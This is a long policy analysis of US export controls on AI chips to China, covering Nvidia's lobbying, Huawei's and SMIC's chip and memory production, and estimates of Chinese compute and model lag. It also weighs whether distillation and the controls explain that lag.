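Nvidia lobbied hard to sell the H200 to China, Trump allowed it, and officials hurried the licenses through. But Trump wanted a trade deal with Xi and might have done the same without any lobbying. Nvidia's influence is also hard to separate from Trump's own judgment. Jensen Huang had long argued that selling China somewhat older chips would hold back China's chip industry, and Trump and Lutnick seem to have come to believe it. If Trump believed it sincerely, the policy was his own, even if he got the idea from Nvidia.

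Some decisions that had no special value to Nvidia were still what one would expect during a trade truce. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, which covers all kinds of goods, in return for rare earths. It also apparently added nobody to the Entity List for thirteen months. This is good evidence that Trump's China policy accounts for much of the leniency.

Nvidia did not always win when it and the president wanted different things. It lost its H20 sales in April 2025 despite the dinner and the $500 billion promise, and it has never had permission to sell Blackwell chips to China. Megaspeed is harder to classify. If Axios's sources are right, Trump approved action three times and his Commerce Department did not carry it out. But some officials thought Lutnick had changed the president's mind in private, and Lutnick's stated worry was a trade war rather than Nvidia's profits.

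The limits on BIS investigators suggest special treatment more strongly, because they reportedly applied only to requests to Nvidia. A wish for better relations with China would not explain them. It's hard to see why even a cautious official would need to approve routine questions to Nvidia, though he might want to monitor dealings with a powerful company whose lawyer was already calling. The reporting relies on anonymous sources, and neither Kessler's orders nor his reasons are public.

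Trump's policy does not explain Nvidia's success in Congress. Former congressional aides told Semafor that in 2025 Nvidia's lobbyists said the company could not build chips that report their location, as the proposed Chip Security Act would have required. The lobbyists also said that such a system would be easy to fool and would create security holes. One former aide said his committee spent six months countering what Nvidia had told other offices. Others said the company got several bills weakened because few aides had the technical background to argue. The aides' accounts show that the lobbying was effective, but not that it was dishonest, since some of Nvidia's objections may have been sound.

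Nvidia also gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom about a month before he cleared the H200, raising the suspicion that it bought the decision. The White House had asked for the donation, according to WXXI News, and Huang said it had nothing to do with the chips. At $25,000 a chip, $25 million is the revenue from 1,000 H200s, and BIS went on to approve hundreds of thousands. Nvidia could easily have thought the donation worth making for goodwill alone, so its size is little evidence of whether it bought a decision.

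Documents would settle more of this question than testimony. Drafts of the H200 terms would show which conditions changed after Teter complained, and the other departments' written objections would show which licenses Commerce approved despite them. Some evidence may be gone, because Huang said he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted those with Trump. Lutnick is due to answer questions in Congress on December 17.

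## Did the controls push China to make its own chips?

The controls on AI chips gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but the controls on chipmaking machines and memory limited how many chips those chipmakers could make. Whether the policy backfired depends largely on which effect was stronger.

### The backfire argument

Nvidia's chips are faster than Huawei's and easier to program, so Washington's restrictions gave Chinese chipmakers orders they could not have won in open competition. They can spend the income on better designs and factories, and they learn about faults from their customers. Nvidia loses revenue it could have spent on research. Defence24 adds that this kind of leverage works only once, because a country that has felt the threat will look for substitutes even if the supplier relents.

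Eric Xu, who leads Huawei, conceded that Chinese chips are weaker than imported ones but said they appeal to customers because their supply is guaranteed, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. The article also reports that the American ban on the H20 in 2025 alarmed Beijing, which then steered companies toward domestic chips.

China's AI chip market has moved as the argument predicts. Jensen Huang put Nvidia's share at 50% in May 2025. By the first half of 2026 it was 34%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The figures in the 2025 column below are calculated backward from IDC's growth rates.

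| AI chips shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 1.2 million | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | Over 300,000 | 572,000 | 28% |
| All others | Under 400,000 | 758,000 | 38% |
| Total | About 1.9 million | 2.0 million | 100% |

The other sellers, including Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, gained more than Huawei. But IDC counts slow and fast chips equally, and it did not say which Nvidia products it included. Nvidia had delivered hardly any H200s in China by June 2026, so the 678,000 Nvidia chips IDC counted were probably weaker models, smuggled chips or both.

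Beijing also caused part of the shift by making companies seek approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, so the controls weren't the only cause of Nvidia's lost market share.

### What China was already spending

China raised $22 billion for a chip fund in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024, according to Defence24, which also mentions reports of another package of up to $70 billion. Blablová and Rahman note that a 2017 state plan for AI already named hardware as one of the country's weak points.

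The controls may still have enlarged the effort. The 2019 fund was 32% bigger than the 2014 fund, and the 2024 fund was 64% bigger than the 2019 one. If the 2024 fund had grown by only 32%, it would have been about $38 billion, so by this crude measure the controls added around $9 billion, less than the price of one leading-edge factory. But the 2019 fund may itself have been a response to American pressure, which began in 2018. In that case, only the 2014 fund shows what China would have done without that pressure.

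Huawei's spending changed far more. It bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis forecast (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). This is probably the best evidence that the controls backfired. But Washington had blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020, so the company needed its own factories before BIS wrote the first chip rule. Patel and colleagues think China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever chips the US let it buy, and would use American chips only until its own production caught up.

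### Making the processor without the best machines

The Chinese foundry SMIC makes most of the processors for the current generation of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. TSMC's extreme-ultraviolet machines can print very fine circuit lines on a silicon wafer in one exposure to light. SMIC has only older machines, so it prints the finest layers in several overlapping passes, each of which takes time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay about the same through 2030.

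The share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) that work is called the yield. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimeters with a yield of 70%. At the same density of defects, the yield of any other die would be

yield = 0.7^(area / 137)

This gives a yield of 12% for a die of 800 square millimeters. Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimeters, of which 18% would work. Its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters, of which 35% would work. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it would produce over three times as many working ones. This is probably why Huawei shrank the dies, even though smaller ones leave less room for arithmetic circuits. SMIC's actual yields are not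 public. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of under 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometer process, compared with 90% for TSMC's.

The controls on chipmaking machines have slowed SMIC, but it has kept expanding, partly because the United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch suppliers on the understanding that their governments will impose matching rules. Patel and colleagues found that those rules often came six months late or never, and that Chinese factories used the time to order years' worth of machines. In September 2025, ASML could still ship China an older model capable of 7-nanometer work, even to some SMIC sites.

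American suppliers have also looked for ways around the rules. In September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials, a California company, that it needed a license to supply SMIC. The company then partly built machines in the United States, sent them with nearly all the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary to be finished, and sold them to SMIC as Korean goods. BIS decided that the machines were still American goods. In February 2026 it imposed a penalty of about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the sales, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. The sales were therefore worth about $126 million, compared with the $1.4 billion of equipment the company legally sold SMIC from 2016 to 2020.

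### The processors that TSMC made for Huawei

SMIC did not make most of the processors behind Huawei's early growth in AI chips. In the autumn of 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC, which had made matching dies for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, stopped supplying it. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of 7 nanometers or finer that could be used for AI.

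By then TSMC had shipped most of the dies. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had received more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues count 2.9 million. Epoch AI puts the price of the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 to $250 a die, depending on the count. Huawei was selling the 910B, which needs one such die, for around $16,000.

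Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so those chips needed about 2 million dies, and TSMC's alone could have covered both years. SMIC made some, but Huawei's growth in those years came largely from TSMC's production in Taiwan, so it does not prove that China is self-sufficient. TechInsights also found older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in several 910Cs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

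TSMC says it followed the rules. In April 2025, sources told Reuters that the company could be fined $1 billion or more, in line with the legal maximum of twice the value of the $500 million sale.

BIS had tried to prevent this kind of deception. In its 2023 rules, it told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It later found that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits, and that a customer could order a die below the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. A contract might also forbid the foundry from studying the customer's design file.

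In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore switched to facts that a foundry or packager can check, namely the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. A foundry must now presume that any advanced logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below needs a license. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* gives three ways to overcome the presumption:

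- An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and verifies the transistor count.
- An approved packaging company verifies the transistor count.

BIS started with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, and 24 packagers. Companies headquartered in China cannot join either list. Under this rule, TSMC could not have relied on Sophgo's statements about its own chips to send it unpackaged wafers.

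Huawei may still have obtained some chips from TSMC. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that it was using shell companies to get network switches and data center processors. These don't train AI models, but making them in Taiwan leaves SMIC more capacity for chips that do. The November 2026 rule took away most Chinese designers' remaining ways to overcome the presumption. TSMC then reportedly held up several shipments to Chinese and other customers while it checked them (The Vanguard USA, *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule*, 2026), though it has not confirmed this. A 16-nanometer process is about ten years old, and the presumption can also cover chips for phones and cars.

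### The memory shortage

Huawei's most serious shortage is now HBM. Connecting its stacked layers is difficult even for companies that can already make good ordinary memory.

Only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E memory stacks made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, work, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips use HBM3E. CXMT would need to process almost three times as much silicon to match SK Hynix's output. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

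CXMT has enough money but lacks experience and some of the machines it needs. Its profit in the first nine months of 2026 was 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion), more than a third of the size of China's 2024 chip fund, and came mostly from ordinary memory. The controls also have gaps. Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading equipment from Japan for making the vertical connections, and that BIS had never put the company on the Entity List.

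Huawei's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory hid the shortage for a while. The December 2024 rule gave sellers until the end of the month to comply, and in those weeks Samsung sent China 7 million stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate the whole stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes a version that can move 4,096 bits at a time, twice as many as the newest industry standard, HBM4. This version joins whole wafers directly together, which requires very precise alignment and may lower the yield. Huawei has not said who makes its memory.

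### Why the forecasts differ

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every processor SMIC could produce, but that CXMT's memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. People who quote the larger figure as a prediction of Huawei's output leave out the memory shortage that the forecast was about.

A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026, in this mix:

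| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The two forecasts agree closely about Chinese HBM. They differ mainly on the 950PR, which Huawei seems to have designed around the HBM shortage. Huawei built it to process users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed, and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but half of Huawei's 2026 output now depends on it.

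Epoch AI estimates that all 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's worldwide output of 23 million H100-equivalents. By May 2026, BIS had approved exports to China of H200s and similar chips with about as much computing power as those 1.5 million.

Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's output will be about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 counts only chips with Chinese HBM, leaving out smuggled memory and the 950PR. On that measure Huawei's share would still grow, from about half a percent in 2026, and it would make roughly a million H100-equivalents in 2028. The share stays low because Nvidia's chips improve while Huawei's memory supply catches up. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute out of each gigabyte, a combined lead of about 200 times. By 2028 it would have 11 times as much usable HBM and get 9 times as much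 compute out of each gigabyte, a lead of about 100 times.

The percentages can also mislead because Nvidia can compete with Huawei in China only with the chips it can sell there. Huawei can therefore have under 4% of Nvidia's compute and 28% of the Chinese market. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but over four times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese AI companies were using in early 2026.

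Some forecasters are more optimistic about China. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* expects Chinese AI processors to stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028, and HBM4-class memory to do so in 2028. It cites Huawei's AI chip revenue, which it says rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the $12 billion that Huawei reportedly expects for all of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). CXMT's yields also make 2028 look early for the memory.

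The forecasts weaken the simplest version of the backfire argument. New customers help a chipmaker grow only if it can make more chips, and Xu admits that Huawei cannot meet demand even within China. If the United States had restricted Nvidia's sales but let Huawei keep using TSMC and Korean memory, the policy might well have created a strong rival. Patel and colleagues think that Huawei would have made far more Ascends without controls. Lifting only the limits on Nvidia's chips would take customers from Huawei, but it would hardly reduce Huawei's output while demand exceeds supply. The backfire argument is stronger over a longer period, because the extra income could pay for factories and research.

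### Huawei's next chips

Huawei has published chip plans through the end of the decade. The arithmetic speeds for the 960 and 970 are based on its promise to double performance with each generation.

| Chip | Expected | Speed, in H100s | Memory speed, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 | From early 2027 | About 1 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | About 2 | 14.4 |

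Huawei's Ascend 970 would come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would still be four years behind. The 960's memory would be faster than the 8 terabytes a second of Nvidia's B300, but slower than the 22 of Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so Huawei has to get most of the improvement from larger dies or more dies per chip. Both make manufacturing failures more expensive.

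Huawei's bigger hope is LogicFolding, which Defence24 cites as the kind of innovation that the controls provoked. Huawei stacks two layers of transistors instead of shrinking them. It is starting with phone processors and plans to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, half of the stacks made from two phone dies would work, but fewer than 2% of the stacks made from two 800-square-millimeter dies would. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. However, Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced layers in 2028.

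Huawei is most competitive in connecting chips. It plans to sell systems that link 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. But the chips can't all exchange data at full speed, so the software has to keep most traffic between neighboring chips.

### DeepSeek and the software

The controls may have helped Huawei most in software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Developers would have had little reason to try Ascend again if they could get enough Nvidia chips.

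DeepSeek did try again, and Huawei says that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, a smaller DeepSeek model released in 2026. In September the two companies published programming tools for the Ascend 950, including a library for communication between chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. In December, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its models for customers on Ascend chips. It said that each chip earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. At that rate, a chip costing $20,000, Epoch AI's guess for the 950DT, would earn back its purchase price in about seven weeks of full use, before electricity and other costs. DeepSeek has a reason to advertise the platform, but its figure suggests that Ascend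 chips are commercially useful for running models.

Training a leading model is a harder test of Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its next flagship, V5, in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). People familiar with the work told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that the work had already started and that success would show that Chinese chips can handle frontier training at scale.

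One successful run would not end the memory shortage, and DeepSeek would still have to compete with ByteDance, Tencent and other buyers for Huawei's chips. But it would weaken the case for reopening the market to keep China dependent on Nvidia. Companies that have already rewritten their software for Ascend would have less reason to switch back, even if Washington removed every limit on Nvidia's chips.

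## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI or its military use?

Chinese companies have roughly a fifth as much compute as the United States, and their best models are about six to nine months behind. The controls have probably widened both gaps, but it is uncertain by how much, because Chinese AI companies also earn less money to spend on chips and may have made up lost ground by copying American models. There is very little evidence about the controls' effect on China's military, but simple arithmetic suggests they can do little to keep it from getting the chips it needs.

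### China's share of the world's compute

In early 2026 ChinaTalk published two counts of the compute available to Chinese companies. Aqib Zakaria added up the supply:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
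| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Zakaria counted Chinese-made chips at their advertised speed, which probably overstates their performance, since Blablová and Rahman describe the software for these chips as buggy and poorly documented.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked backward from what Chinese AI systems do:

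1. Inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so inference takes 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

Step 4 seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests and training runs, while the 20% is the share of chips that are working. On Corvino's figures, only about 271,000 H100e are working on average, 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure. ChinaTalk took the match between the two counts as a sign that they were on the right track, but it is probably a coincidence, and the supply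 count is the better guide.

A reader of the supply article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, the total equals 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria places inside China. If they were counting 8-bit operations, it equals 800,000.

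Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share much lower, at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100 equivalents. That figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling and ChinaTalk's for rentals brings it to 2.7 million, so the two groups' estimates roughly agree.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records and Chinese production that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, a ratio of about seven to one. The ratio is closer to five to one if China's share includes the chips that Chinese companies rent outside China.

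Google alone holds about 5 million H100e, nearly twice ChinaTalk's figure for all Chinese companies. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. All the Chinese numbers could be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because little about them is public.

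### How far behind are Chinese models?

Some analysts measure the gap as the number of months since an American model first did as well as the newest Chinese one. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), did it for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did the same in July. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is a Beijing developer.

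Others compare scores on a single date. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison on the LiveBench test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* uses an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis.

| Who measured | When | Chinese model | Distance behind the best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
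| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best at each time | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% (81.1 against 83.4) |
| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 28% (47 against 65) |

A gap of 3% and a gap of eight months can describe the same two models, because easy tests hide differences. CAISI's method shows why. It gives each model a capability score and each task a difficulty score on the same scale, and assumes that only the difference between them matters:

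chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) / 400))

On this scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a lead that multiplies the odds by about 14. The formula then predicts these success rates:

| How often GPT-5.5 solves a task | How often V4 Pro should solve it |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.6% |
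| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |

V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 get similar scores on tests made up mostly of easy tasks. CAISI found that V4 Pro solved 96% or 97% of the problems on three mathematics competition tests, and GPT-5.5 solved between 96% and 100%. But on PortBench, which tests models on rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) makes a similar point about Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and beat the stronger Claude Fable 5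 on 12.

Developers can train for public tests, knowingly or not. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, a reprint from The Economist, cites an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. He found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. American labs also train for tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls buying training data aimed at particular tests "the industry standard". The wider gap on private tests may therefore only mean that Chinese labs do more of this training, or have less of everything else.

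CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has an institutional interest. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI may have a political agenda and noted that it found a widening gap while Artificial Analysis found a steady one. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not easily have picked them to suit an agenda. Its eight-month gap for V4 Pro is also close to Epoch AI's average, and its six-month gap for GLM-5.2 was favorable to China.

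The gap between American and Chinese models is smallest just after a big Chinese release. In August 2026, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November the leading Chinese model was 18 points behind. New American models account for part of the change, but the two gaps aren't comparable because Artificial Analysis had also revised its tests, which is probably why a newer Kimi model scored 13 points lower than K3 had.

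In judging the controls, I would put more weight on the private tests and the delay in months, which both suggest a real but modest lag. The lag between the best models is also only part of the difference between the two countries. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. On Epoch AI's index they did not, and DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, still scored below OpenAI's o3, from April. But the commentary mainly argued that total compute would matter more than the best model. Two countries with equally good models can run very different numbers of copies, and with a five-to-one advantage in compute, the United States could serve about five times as many users or AI agents.

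### What DeepSeek's results showed

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. Nvidia briefly lost 17% of its value, and many people concluded that the controls had failed.

The results did show that good engineering can replace a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, while Grok 3, which the American company xAI released a month later, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶, nearly 90 times as many. The two scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index (139.3 and 138.7). R1 also easily beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained two years earlier with about five times as much compute.

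But V3 was a test of the weak 2022 rules, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with them. Chips stay useful for years, so new limits take time to have an effect. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* describes DeepSeek as an exception that could keep training in China because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans.

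DeepSeek disclosed that training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This low figure was easy to misread because it covers one training run and leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts. Corvino adds 50% for underreporting, reasoning that Chinese labs under export controls have strong incentives to play down the compute they use.

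R1 also did less than its reputation suggests. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found them behind American ones on measures including performance and cost. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", which must be an exaggeration. It rates GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 much more highly, which can do many of the programming jobs that Anthropic's customers pay for.

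DeepSeek's next year is better evidence that chip shortages can hurt. It had planned to release R2 in May 2025 but missed the date after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. Alibaba and Moonshot overtook it among developers of freely available models, and visits to its chatbot site fell by almost 40% between February and July. However, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), and it still had Nvidia chips to go back to. Beijing's push for self-sufficiency therefore caused at least part of the delay, although Beijing might not have pushed so hard without the American controls.

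### What Chinese laboratories say about shortages

A reporter for Understanding AI visited several leading Chinese AI companies on a ten-day trip in 2026 and concluded that compute shortages were holding them back. In January, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) had reported that executives were lowering their expectations because of the compute gap.

The most specific accounts come from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters after the November 2026 rule on rented compute, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. If it lost them all, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and one source said the capacity available in China could not make up the difference. Its next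 flagship model, Kimi K4, might be delayed until mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on theirs.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It released GLM-5.4 instead, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and GLM-5.5 might now come out in the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times its size. If that is true, it shows a shortage pushing engineers toward efficiency.

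A developer that is behind has a reason to blame Washington, but Moonshot's sources were admitting a weakness that could worry investors. Other Chinese developers sound more confident. When Elon Musk predicted in June that China would match then-current American models by early 2027, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

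Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centers than developers who combine Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones do.

### How much of the lag did the controls cause?

A rough model helps to show how large an effect to expect. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, and that every lab's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as world sales of AI compute have. A lab's effective compute then grows 3 × 2.5 = 7.5-fold a year. A lab with 1/k of its rival's compute reaches the same ability after a delay of

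delay in years = ln(k) / ln(7.5)

By this formula, halving a lab's compute delays it by about four months, and cutting its compute to a fifth delays it by about ten. A large loss of compute therefore produces a lag that sounds small. The invented figures used earlier, in which controls cut China's compute from 5.3 million to 2.0 million H100e, imply a delay of about six months.

The model is crude because it treats each country as a single lab, while the best AI model depends on how much compute one company can gather in one place. Still, it predicts a ten-month Chinese lag from a five-to-one US compute advantage, and Epoch AI's average is seven months. Chinese developers seem to do somewhat better than their compute would suggest, so something else must be helping them.

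Distillation, or training on the answers of American models, is the most obvious candidate. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, that would be 400 billion tokens. This would be far too little for pretraining, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, but a huge supply of worked examples for post-training, which refines the model for particular tasks.

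Post-training has become the more compute-intensive stage. In ChinaTalk's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and was on course to use 55% by the end of 2026. Distillation thus lets a developer skip some of the most compute-intensive work, which helps labs that lack chips the most.

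Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Moonshot has said that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. But the accusation has independent support. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese scientific papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and found that Chinese models were learning from the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems. A source later told Reuters that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy.

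If copying explains much of China's progress, good Chinese models are weak evidence that the controls failed. The controls may have limited compute as intended while distillation hid the effect. Chinese labs could then also follow closely but not easily take the lead, since a model trained on another's answers has little to learn from it once the two are equally good.

Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence credits China's progress to its growing expertise and to researchers who adapt models to the hardware they have. Qian doubts that talent gives China an advantage over the United States. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much. She adds that researchers are less free to try new ideas where compute is scarce, which makes Chinese labs less attractive.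 If so, the controls also slow Chinese AI more gradually, by making it harder for Chinese labs to hire researchers.

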